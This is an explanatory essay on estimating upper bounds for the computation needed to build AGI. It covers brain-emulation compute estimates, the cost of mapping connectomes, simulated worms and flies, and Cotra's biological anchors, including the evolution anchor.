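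The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information around. The research group AI Impacts estimated that signals in the brain cross 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections per second. The few computers it examined had about 1.7 × 10⁹ such crossings per second for every 10¹² FLOP/s. If brains have the same ratio, they are comparable to computers with roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Their ratio may be different, though, and Carlsmith includes the method mainly to encourage further work.

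Carlsmith takes the mechanistic method most seriously, and his best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is in the middle of its range. The methods are not entirely independent, since most rely on the same uncertain facts about the brain. They could also all be wrong in the same direction if neuroscientists have missed something important that their instruments can't detect.

### Matching a brain and copying one

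Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is for software that need not resemble anyone's brain, but an emulation has to reproduce a particular person's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a copy that behaves and learns like a human from one that also keeps most of the memories and skills of the person scanned. The ceiling argument depends on the second, more demanding kind, because only that kind doesn't need to be trained.

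Understanding a system can reveal shortcuts that aren't available to someone who merely copies it. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100 graphics processor, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high.

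A similar shortcut may work for the brain. Recordings suggest that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often follows only about ten underlying variables. A programmer who knew what the variables meant could perhaps calculate them directly without modelling the neurons. Someone copying a brain without that knowledge would have to model the neurons, and might erase a memory by averaging over them instead. Kurzweil made a similar distinction, estimating that 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ calculations per second would reproduce the brain's functions but allowing up to 10¹⁹ for a simulation that captures someone's personality.

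Sandberg and Bostrom expect the first emulations to need more detail than later ones, because nobody will yet know what is safe to leave out. So the workshop's range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ is more relevant to a bound based on copying the brain than Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵.

### Scaling up a simulated mouse cortex

A 2025 simulation provides a rough check on the level 5 estimate. SciTechDaily reported that the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse's cortex, the brain's outer layer, on the Fugaku supercomputer. The model had nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It included the neurons' branches, synapse activation and electrical signals across membranes, which is roughly what Sandberg and Bostrom mean by electrophysiology.

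Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, or processing units. SciTechDaily does not give the number of nodes used or the simulation's speed relative to a living brain, so scaling it to a human brain requires assumptions about both:

1. Assume that the simulation used the whole machine at full speed, 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This overstates the cost if it used fewer nodes or left some of their capacity idle.
2. Assume that one simulated second took one second. If it took ten, emulating a brain at normal speed would need ten times as much computing power.
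3. Assume that the cost grows in proportion to the number of synapses. A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, which is 3,800 to 38,000 times as many as the model.
4. Assume that human neurons need no more detail than mouse neurons, that the rest of the brain costs as much per synapse as the cortex, and that a larger machine loses no extra time passing signals between its nodes.

Multiplying 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by 3,800 and by 38,000 gives about 1.5 × 10²¹ and 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. Scaling by the number of neurons instead, from 10 million to 86 billion, gives 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If the simulation ran a hundred times slower than a living brain, all of these estimates would be a hundred times higher.

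The result is close to the roadmap's 10²² for level 5. An appendix to the roadmap gives only 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for 10¹¹ neurons of 10⁴ compartments each, because it allows 1,200 FLOP per compartment per second. According to Carlsmith, Izhikevich's 1,200 FLOP covers just one millisecond of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Correcting for this raises the appendix's figure to 1.2 × 10²¹, which is also close.

Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute said the project gave the team confidence that much larger models are achievable. The project is good evidence that computers can run models this detailed, but it doesn't show that this much detail is enough to reproduce what a mouse does with its cortex.

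### Comparing the estimates with today's computers

The fastest scientific supercomputers now exceed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. For each estimate, the table shows how many 10¹⁸ FLOP/s machines an emulation would need to run at the speed of a living brain.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Machines of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 1/10,000 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 1/1,000 |
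| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1/50 |
| Roadmap, level 4 | 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| Mouse cortex, scaled up by synapses | 1.5 × 10²¹ to 1.5 × 10²² | 1,500 to 15,000 |
| Roadmap, level 5 | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Roadmap, level 6 | 10²⁵ | 10 million |
| Roadmap, level 10 | 10⁴³ | 10²⁵ |

Large AI data centres offer more operations per second, but only in low-precision arithmetic. A site with half a million AI chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second, could in theory reach 10²¹ per second. Ten such sites would match level 5. Carlsmith guesses that low-precision (8-bit) numbers would be adequate for synapses, but a detailed electrical model might need higher precision.

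Brain emulation requires memory as well as speed. At 288 gigabytes per chip, half a million chips would hold 144,000 terabytes, enough for level 5 but not for the million terabytes of level 6. Izhikevich once ran a brain simulation on a smaller machine without the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapses, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the copy's body would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a convincing environment several times that. This is negligible if the brain needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but if it needs only 10¹⁵, simulating the world around it could take about half as much computation as simulating the brain.

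Someone without enough hardware could run the emulation slowly. On a 10¹⁸ FLOP/s machine, a level 5 emulation would take almost three hours to simulate one second of brain activity, and about nine years to simulate an eight-hour working day. One slow emulation might show whether the method works, but it wouldn't be much use as a researcher.

### Using the highest estimate as a bound

The estimates in the table differ by 29 powers of ten, but the highest can still serve as an upper bound. If a forecaster is sure that an emulation would work at some level of detail down to level 10, then 10⁴³ FLOP/s is enough to run it, whichever level is needed.

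Such a bound has almost no practical use, because it would hold whether AGI could run on a laptop or needed more hardware than people will ever build. Even 10⁴³ is not quite certain to be enough, because Sandberg and Bostrom have no estimate for a brain whose behaviour depends on quantum interactions between molecules.

A high estimate is very likely to be enough computation, but a lower one is more informative if it holds. The estimate of 10²² for level 5 is within reach of a very large project, but it is an upper bound only if no detail finer than level 5 affects what the copy can do.

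Experiments could make the lower figures more certain. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest modelling a small system at the highest possible resolution, then removing detail until its behaviour noticeably changes. If an emulated worm or fly behaved the same at level 4 as at level 6, that would be a reason to expect human emulation to need closer to 10¹⁸ than 10²⁵ FLOPS. A human brain might still depend on details that a fly's does not.

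## Finding out whether a scan can be turned into a working brain

Besides a fast enough computer, engineers would need to image a brain finely enough to see its synapses, then turn the images into a model that behaves like the original. Estimates in FLOP/s leave out both steps. Researchers have imaged the whole brains of small animals, so they can at least estimate what imaging a larger one would cost. Nobody has yet completed the second step for any animal.

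### The price of a mouse connectome

To map a brain's wiring, researchers usually:

1. preserve a dead brain chemically and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick
2. photograph every slice with an electron microscope
3. use software to line up the photographs and trace each neuron from slice to slice
4. check the tracing by eye and correct it, which they call proofreading

The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two neurons into one. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), correcting these errors takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is bigger and has more branches.

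In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. According to Schons, the estimate was $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, also cites $800 million from the same estimate for the software stage.

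The summary of Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with existing technology. Dividing the cost by this gives a plausible $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. But at 2,000 hours per person-year, 100,000 person-years allows less than three hours per neuron. At 40 hours per neuron, the job would take 1.4 million person-years. About 52 million of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most neurons are very small, which may explain part of the gap.

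Schons now thinks that researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He bases this on three recent developments:

- **Expansion microscopy.** Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells, enlarging it up to twenty times, so that they can see synapses with light microscopes. Payne expects this to cut the cost of imaging to a tenth.
- **Protein barcodes.** E11 Bio, the non-profit organisation where Payne works, gets each neuron to make a random combination of proteins, which dyes then reveal as colours. With 18 proteins, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, so neighbouring neurons rarely look alike.
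- **Automated tracing.** Google's PATHFINDER software learned from thousands of human-checked neurons what real ones look like, and it rejects joins that look wrong. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

Applying these savings to the Wellcome figures tests the claim. Imaging would cost $20–30 million. The software stage would cost $8–80 million, because Payne expects more efficient programs to make it 10 to 100 times cheaper. Proofreading would cost $88–263 million. The total of about $120–370 million is closer to another estimate in Schons's essay: "low hundreds of millions" for the first mouse and tens of millions for each later one.

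These are still forecasts, and E11 Bio is forecasting the success of its own technology. The calculation assumes that the savings can be combined, but PATHFINDER works on greyscale images, while the cheaper imaging relies on light microscopes and coloured labels. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has mapped densely is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, and proofreaders have finished only a small fraction of its neurons. An American government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, but Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that Congress had cut the funding for such work by 40% in 2024 and that a further 20% cut followed.

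### Scaling the price up to a human brain

A mouse brain has a volume of around 500 mm³ and a human brain around 1,200,000 mm³, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). The human brain is therefore 1,200,000 ÷ 500 = 2,400 times larger. If every cost grows in proportion to volume:

| Work | Mouse | Human (× 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging, 2023 methods | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
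| Alignment and tracing by software, 2023 methods | $800 million | $1.9 trillion |
| Proofreading, 2023 methods | $7–21 billion | $17–50 trillion |
| Whole map, Schons's lowest figure | $100 million | $240 billion |
| Whole map, 2023 prices less the claimed savings | $120–370 million | $290–890 billion |

With the 2023 methods, proofreading one human brain would take 240 million person-years. Imaging it in five years would take 48,000 electron microscopes.

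Schons instead multiplies by 1,000, close to the ratio of neuron counts (86 billion to 70 million, or about 1,200), and estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion. Volume is probably the better guide. Microscopes have to image all the tissue, however many neurons it contains, and someone has to trace the wiring that makes up much of it. A human brain has about twice as much tissue per neuron as a mouse brain.

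Storing the images is also expensive. Payne says keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so a human brain would cost at least $2.4 trillion at the same rate. Zanichelli and colleagues describe compression methods that shrink such data up to 128-fold, which could cut the cost for a human brain to about $19 billion. Otherwise, researchers would have to process the images as they arrive and discard most of them.

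The cheaper methods may not work as well on people. Neurons make the barcode proteins only if researchers add new genes to them while the neurons are alive. Mapping a human brain would therefore require either genetically altering cells throughout a living person's brain or doing without barcodes and relying on software such as PATHFINDER.

### What the worm's wiring has and hasn't yielded

Even a perfect connectome shows only which neurons touch and how many synapses they share. Researchers have had the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, which makes the worm the longest-running test of how much behaviour they can predict from a connectome.

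The 1986 map lists about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Its makers assembled it from several worms, and other researchers have since mapped about ten more. The map has helped researchers choose experiments and is the basis for simulated worms. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling, but its simulated neurons send commands to the body without receiving any sensory signals back.

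BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, added this feedback. Its simulated worm moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag, but the model includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. The team compared single-cell models with electrical recordings for just five neurons and estimated the others from similar cells. They adjusted the synapse strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no simulation of the worm accounts for neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can reach neurons without going through a synapse.

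Experiments suggest this is a serious omission. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and watched how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because some travelled outside the synapses. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in 40–50% of their synaptic connections. This may mean that many of the connections hardly matter, or that a model assembled from several worms combines parts that don't belong together.

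Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks to predict neural activity from recordings of 284 worms, without using the worms' wiring. The networks could predict about 20 time steps ahead, or roughly 15 to 20 seconds. Extending this to 180 steps would take about 30 times as much data, or some 8,400 worms.

Critics of emulation often cite the worm, because its nervous system is tiny and researchers have had four decades to work on it. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. Its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow, and the best recordings capture about half of its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. Most of its neurons also signal with graded voltages instead of spikes. This is a fair explanation for the slow progress, but it also implies that the wiring wasn't enough without recordings.

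### Predicting a fly's behaviour from its wiring

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* estimates that 287 researchers and a group of volunteers spent 33 person-years proofreading it.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this map to simulate the whole brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires and resets when the total reaches a threshold. Every neuron has the same threshold and the same rate of leakage. The effect of a spike from neuron A on neuron B is:

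effect = (+1 or −1) × (number of synapses from A to B) × w

The sign depends on whether A excites or inhibits other neurons, which software predicted from the images. The number w is the same for every synapse in the brain and is the only one the team fitted. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fires at about 80% of its maximum rate.

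The team then tested the model on feeding and antenna grooming. They activated sensory neurons in the model and checked which neurons responded against recordings from real flies. They also predicted which neurons a fly needs for each behaviour and which ones would trigger it, then tested the predictions by switching those neurons off or on in living flies. Of 164 predictions, 91% held. One prediction, that a little-studied group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, was new to biologists.

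This is good evidence that wiring contains a lot of information about what a brain does, since the team measured almost nothing else about the neurons. But the evidence comes from two circuits that biologists already understood well. Most of the simulated brain stays inactive until someone activates it, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. The model also has no gap junctions or learning, and it treats dopamine as a simple excitatory signal, although dopamine can change how a whole circuit behaves.

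Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a model of about 45,000 neurons with the wiring of the fly's visual system. They kept the wiring fixed and trained the unknown properties, such as synapse strengths, until the model could detect motion in film clips. The activity of the model's neurons matched recordings from about 25 independent studies that the team had not used in training. The training worked partly because the team already knew what the circuit does.

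### What Eon Systems' simulated fly shows

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. The company called it the first upload of a brain that shows several behaviours. Троицкий вариант's *Муха на экране* ("The Fly on the Screen"), an article in a Russian science newspaper, traces where each part came from:

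| Part of the simulated fly | Source |
|---|---|
| Wiring of the brain | Measured, from the 2024 connectome |
| Activity of the neurons | Shiu and colleagues' model |
| Vision | A 2024 model of the fly's visual system |
| Body and physics | NeuroMechFly and MuJoCo, existing software that anyone can use |
| Link from motor neurons to joints | Designed by Eon's engineers and partly trained |

Eon's contribution was to connect the parts in a loop, so that the body's movements change what the brain senses. The link from the brain to the joints is the weakest part scientifically, because the 2024 map covers the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs. Nobody scanned that fly's muscles either. Eon's engineers had to decide how firing in the brain would move the legs, so a lifelike walk could come from their design as easily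 as from the wiring.

A team led by Bingni Brunton at the University of Washington soon demonstrated the problem by connecting the wiring of the *C. elegans* worm to the same kind of simulated fly body. Between the two, they put a small network they had trained to reproduce a real fly's steps. The creature, which they called a digital sphinx, walked convincingly, even though a worm has no legs and has fewer neurons than a fly uses to control its legs. Convincing movement is therefore weak evidence that the simulated brain is accurate.

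The best evidence for Eon's fly is still the 91% result, which predates the company and doesn't measure how accurately the whole fly behaves. Eon's announcement gave another figure, 95%, which Троицкий вариант could not find in the original paper. In March, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had released code for the brain model but not for the link to the body. By October 2026 Eon had not published a peer-reviewed account. Philip Shiu, the first author of the brain model, is now Eon's chief engineer and co-wrote the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation. Much of the favourable evidence about flies therefore comes from people with a stake in it.

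A newer map could replace some of the guesswork. In September 2026, Google, the Janelia research campus and others published a map of a male fly's complete brain and nerve cord, which contain about 166,700 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Because the map includes the nerve cord, modellers can follow the wiring to the motor neurons, though they still have to model the muscles separately.

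### Copying a brain without understanding it

The fly models work as well as they do partly because their makers knew what the circuits do. Supporters of emulation disagree about whether people could copy a human brain without such knowledge. The economist Robin Hanson argues in his book *The Age of Em* that they could:

1. The main function of a brain is to turn incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes in its own state.
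2. Evolution designed the brain to do this reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be mostly isolated from everything else going on in the cells.
3. Brain cells are small and have limited complexity, so scientists will eventually learn how each kind handles signals.
4. The brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do. Good models of the cells, together with a good scan, are therefore enough to emulate the brain.

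He points out that artificial ears and eyes already work without reproducing all the biology of the originals.

Byrnes, in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), agrees that researchers should start by mapping a human brain. He doubts that they could get the model to work afterwards without finding out what the brain's parts are for. His examples include:

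- **Milk release.** When a rat's young suckle, neurons that make the hormone oxytocin all fire together every few minutes. No synapses or electrical junctions link them. Researchers who knew exactly what they were trying to explain needed decades to build a model that reproduced the bursts, which turned out to involve chemicals released from dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.
- **Taste aversion.** An animal that becomes sick hours after eating something learns to avoid it. Some of the chemical changes that probably make this possible last for up to eight hours, so an experimenter who studied those neurons for a few seconds at a time would get puzzling data.
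- **The lobster's stomach.** For decades researchers have had a wiring diagram of the neurons that control its rhythm, and they still can't fully explain how the circuit works.
- **Slow receptors.** Many receptors on neurons set off chains of reactions inside the cell, which can change how it learns or which genes it uses, over almost any length of time.

An upload doesn't need to produce milk, and Byrnes accepts that some of his examples look unimportant on their own. But he worries that ordinary thinking depends on similar mechanisms. He suspects, for instance, that people find it easier to use an idea they had three hours ago than one they last thought about yesterday. A copied scientist without this ability might do poor research.

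Hanson could reply that better measurements of cells would find all of these things. If the cell models were complete, the oxytocin bursts would appear in the emulation whether or not anyone knew what they were for. But it is hard to know when the models are complete. Suppose engineers switch on an emulation with 86 billion neurons and it has a seizure. Any of thousands of cell properties could be wrong. If the engineers know that a particular circuit should produce a burst every few minutes, they can test that circuit separately, but if they only have a list of neurons and connections, they have no obvious place to start.

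Recordings could replace some of this understanding. If engineers had recorded every neuron in the original brain, they could find where the emulation's activity first went wrong and correct it there. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google is collecting data that would allow something like this for a larval zebrafish. They recorded about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours, then scanned the same animal's brain. Doing this for a human brain is far out of reach, so Byrnes's argument is strongest for the human brain, which the ceiling argument depends on.

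Byrnes also doubts that copying a brain would be simpler than understanding one. He estimates that the brain has at most a few thousand functional parts to understand, because only about 20,000 genes have to specify the brain and the rest of the body. There may be just as many kinds of cell and synapse to measure. If he is right, emulation loses its main appeal as an upper bound, because it would require an unknown amount of research into how intelligence works. People might also learn from that research how to build AI without copying anyone's brain.

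A commenter on the post suggests avoiding the problem by training an artificial neural network on recordings of an animal's behaviour until it acts like the animal. This might produce a capable system, but it would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and its cost would depend on how well machines learn rather than on what it costs to copy a brain.

### Which steps researchers have done, priced or assumed

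| Step | Largest scale reached | Price for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Map the wiring | A whole fly brain and nerve cord | About $19–53 trillion with 2023 methods, or $240–890 billion if the new ones work |
| Record the neurons of a living brain | About 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, or a million neurons in a mouse | None, because no known method would work |
| Work out how each cell and synapse behaves | Partly, for some fly circuits | None |
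| Run the model | 86 billion simplified neurons, at 1/120 of normal speed | Depends on the level of detail |
| Connect a body and check the behaviour | A crawling worm, and a fly that walks, grooms and feeds | None |

The human-sized simulation in the table is a 2024 project by researchers at Fudan University in China, who used 14,000 graphics processors. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the number in a real brain. Like the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, this simulation provides no evidence that the model is correct.

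Recording brain activity is the step with the largest gap between what researchers can do and what a human emulation would need. Measuring a human brain's 86 billion neurons 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements per second, more than eight million times as many as the best mouse recordings, which capture a million neurons twice a second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, because light and electrodes can't reach every neuron without damaging the brain. They propose learning how structure relates to activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then using that relationship to infer from a scan alone how a larger brain's cells behave.

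A human emulation built this way depends on several assumptions that nobody has tested:

- that a scan of a dead brain, perhaps with labels for important molecules, contains enough information to work out how each cell behaves
- that rules learned from fish and flies also apply to human neurons
- that engineers can find the remaining errors without recordings of the original brain

Schons thinks a serious attempt to emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost about $100 million and would test the first assumption. If it succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation to cost about $1 billion and the first human one tens of billions, though he says the true costs could easily be ten times higher. His human figure is lower than the $100 billion he gives for the first human wiring map alone at current equipment prices, so he seems to expect prices to fall further.

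He also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people instead of copying one person's memories and personality. This would weaken the ceiling argument considerably, because a composite might have the general structure of a human brain without an education. Its makers would have to teach it, and Schons's estimate doesn't include that.

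## Pricing evolution and learning instead of the brain itself

Schons expects the first emulations to copy only the general structure of a human brain. Engineers would still have to teach such a copy, which suggests another way to set an upper bound, one that doesn't require scanning a brain. Evolution produced brains that can learn, and learning turned them into the brains of educated adults. A forecaster can estimate how much computation those two processes took, then ask whether the same amount would be enough to produce AI.

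In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimates of this kind. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI model with the methods of that year. She called a model transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition concerns a model's effects, her numbers are not strictly estimates for AGI. Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that introduced them. She used them to make a forecast with a median date of about 2050, but readers can judge the computation estimates separately.

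### Cotra's biological anchors

For evolution, Cotra counts the computation done by all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes her three factors:

- Animals have had neurons for about 6 × 10⁸ years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
- About 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time, and the average one was as small as a nematode, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*.
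- Each of these animals performed about 10⁴ FLOP/s.

The total is 10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Tiny animals matter this much because there are so many of them. Even today, 7 billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each contribute 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes' 10²⁵, and for most of evolutionary history there were no people. The worm and human figures are also consistent per synapse. *C. elegans* has about 5,000 chemical synapses, so 10⁴ FLOP/s is two FLOP/s per synapse, and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain is between one and ten.

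For learning, Cotra counts the computation one brain does from birth to age 32, or about 10⁹ seconds. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that comes to 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's own figure is higher. According to the forum post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, she multiplies her estimates by between 10 and 1,000, because things people build are usually less efficient than their biological counterparts. The post gives her median as 10²⁷ FLOP. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives 10²⁸.

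Three more estimates are for training an artificial neural network the size of a brain. Cotra assumes that the network needs about as much computation as a brain does to handle one second of experience, which for a language model means three or four words of text. From this she estimates how many parameters the network has (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and from the parameters she estimates how much training it needs:

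training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per update × number of updates

The middle factor is what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the network better or worse. This can be a second or less for a network that predicts the next word, but might be years for one that is learning to run a company.

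Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes some of the inputs in a critical dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021): 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience and 10¹³ updates. With a horizon of one second, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP. This rises to 10³² FLOP with a horizon of 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) and 10³⁸ FLOP with a horizon of 10⁹ seconds (32 years). Cotra considers the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her report.

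The network in the genome anchor also computes as fast as a brain, but has only one parameter for each byte of the human genome. That is about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, 400,000 times fewer than the brain-sized network's 3 × 10¹⁴, so training it takes far fewer updates. The training resembles evolution's search for a good genome, but uses a more efficient search method. Cotra considers only long horizons here because a genome can be judged only over an animal's life.

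The table gives her medians as Epoch AI reports them, with the weight she put on each. The last column shows how long training would take with 2020 methods at 10²¹ operations per second, roughly what half a million AI chips can do in theory.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Time at 10²¹ operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime of learning | 10²⁸ | 5% | 4 months |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 3,200 years |
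| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 32,000 years |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 1 million years |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 320 million years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 3 trillion years |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of these estimates, including the evolution figure, are far too low.

### What the lifetime figure leaves out

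The lifetime figure counts the computation a brain performs as a baby grows into a capable adult. Billions of people have grown up this way, so nobody doubts that the process works, but it starts with a newborn brain. Evolution gave that brain its structure and the rules by which experience changes it, and nobody knows how to write either as a program. The lifetime figure leaves out any computation needed to find them. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* treats the lifetime anchor as reasonable if very little intelligence is built in at birth, and the evolution anchor as reasonable if nearly all of it is.

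Existing AI systems show that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough by itself. Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, more than twice the unadjusted figure for a human lifetime, and PaLM was not AGI. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because it implied a substantial chance that the computation used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, would already have been enough for transformative AI.

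### Simulating the world around the neurons

Evolution supplied both the newborn brain and its way of learning, so a full simulation of evolution would not have the same gap. Cotra's evolution anchor is instead the hypothesis that engineers' training methods will be about as efficient as natural selection. Rerunning evolution is more useful for an upper bound, because natural selection has produced human intelligence at least once. Sempere reads the figure this way and believes that anyone who used as much computation as evolution did would have a high chance of success.

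His objection is that 10⁴¹ FLOP pays only for the neurons. What a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so the computer has to simulate the animal's surroundings as well, just as a program learning to play Go has to keep track of the board. Sempere doesn't know how much this adds, but his examples allow some rough calculations:

- The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Running one such world for 10¹⁶ seconds would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible.
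- A supercomputer built for weather and climate research performs 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Running it for 10¹⁶ seconds would take 6 × 10³² FLOP, which is still negligible.
- A separate Minecraft world for each of 10²¹ animals would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, or 50 million times as much as the neurons.

Simulating a whole planet may therefore not be the part that takes the most computation. Global weather models divide the air into blocks kilometres across, far too coarse for a worm looking for food. The amount of computation depends on how much detail each animal needs around it.

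*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues for a much larger count. Natural selection acts on DNA, and an animal's survival depends on its heart, gut and surroundings as well as its neurons. The post therefore counts atoms: 10²⁸ per person, times 10¹⁰ people, times 10⁶ to cover other life and the environment. At one calculation per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, this gives 10⁶⁰ calculations, although the post prints 10⁷⁰. Its author admits that one calculation per second is probably far too few. Like an emulation that tracks every molecule, such a simulation would be more certain to work, but it would need so much computation that the bound is not very informative about AI.

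### Making evolution cheaper

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, doubt that anyone would need to copy nature so closely. They also make their own count of the neurons:

1. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. Giving each as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiply by ten to cover all other animals, which makes 10²⁵.
2. Simulating one neuron takes between 1 FLOP/s, for models that treat groups of neurons together, and about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, for models that divide each neuron into many compartments.
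3. Running a billion years of evolution in one year means running it 10⁹ times faster than it happened.

Multiplying these gives 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, although the paper prints the low end as 10³¹. Over the whole year, the total would be about 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, so Cotra's figure is near the bottom of the range.

Shulman and Bostrom expect engineers to need much less than this, because evolution wasn't aimed at producing intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so natural selection often worked against them. Much of selection acted on contests between parasites and immune systems, and lethal mutations kept recurring. Engineers could instead breed programs in an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures.

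Robots that live and compete in the real world would avoid the computation needed to simulate it. But their evolution could not run faster than real time, so important developments might take millions of years.

Engineers could also skip some of evolution's work. Computers run on electricity, for example, so nobody has to evolve the chemistry that powers cells. It is less clear that engineers could skip everything that evolved before the first neurons. Shulman and Bostrom cite the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argues that earlier evolution organised genomes in a way that makes later improvements easier to find.

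Each saving lowers the bound but also weakens the evidence for it. Evolution's success is evidence that a slow, wasteful search through real animals in a real environment can produce human-level intelligence. It is much weaker evidence that a short search through simple programs in an artificial world can, because no such search has done so.

### How lucky Earth may have been

Even an accurate simulation of an Earth-like planet might not produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare a case in which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one in which it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, anyone who considers the question will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, because otherwise they would not exist. Because of this observation selection effect, one success may be little evidence of how often evolution produces intelligence.

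The difference could dominate the price. If a fraction p of simulated planets produce intelligence, engineers will need 1/p attempts on average:

expected cost = cost of simulating one planet ÷ p

If simulating one planet takes 10⁴¹ FLOP and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the expected compute needed for one success is 10⁴⁴ FLOP. If the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, it rises to 10¹⁰⁴¹ FLOP.

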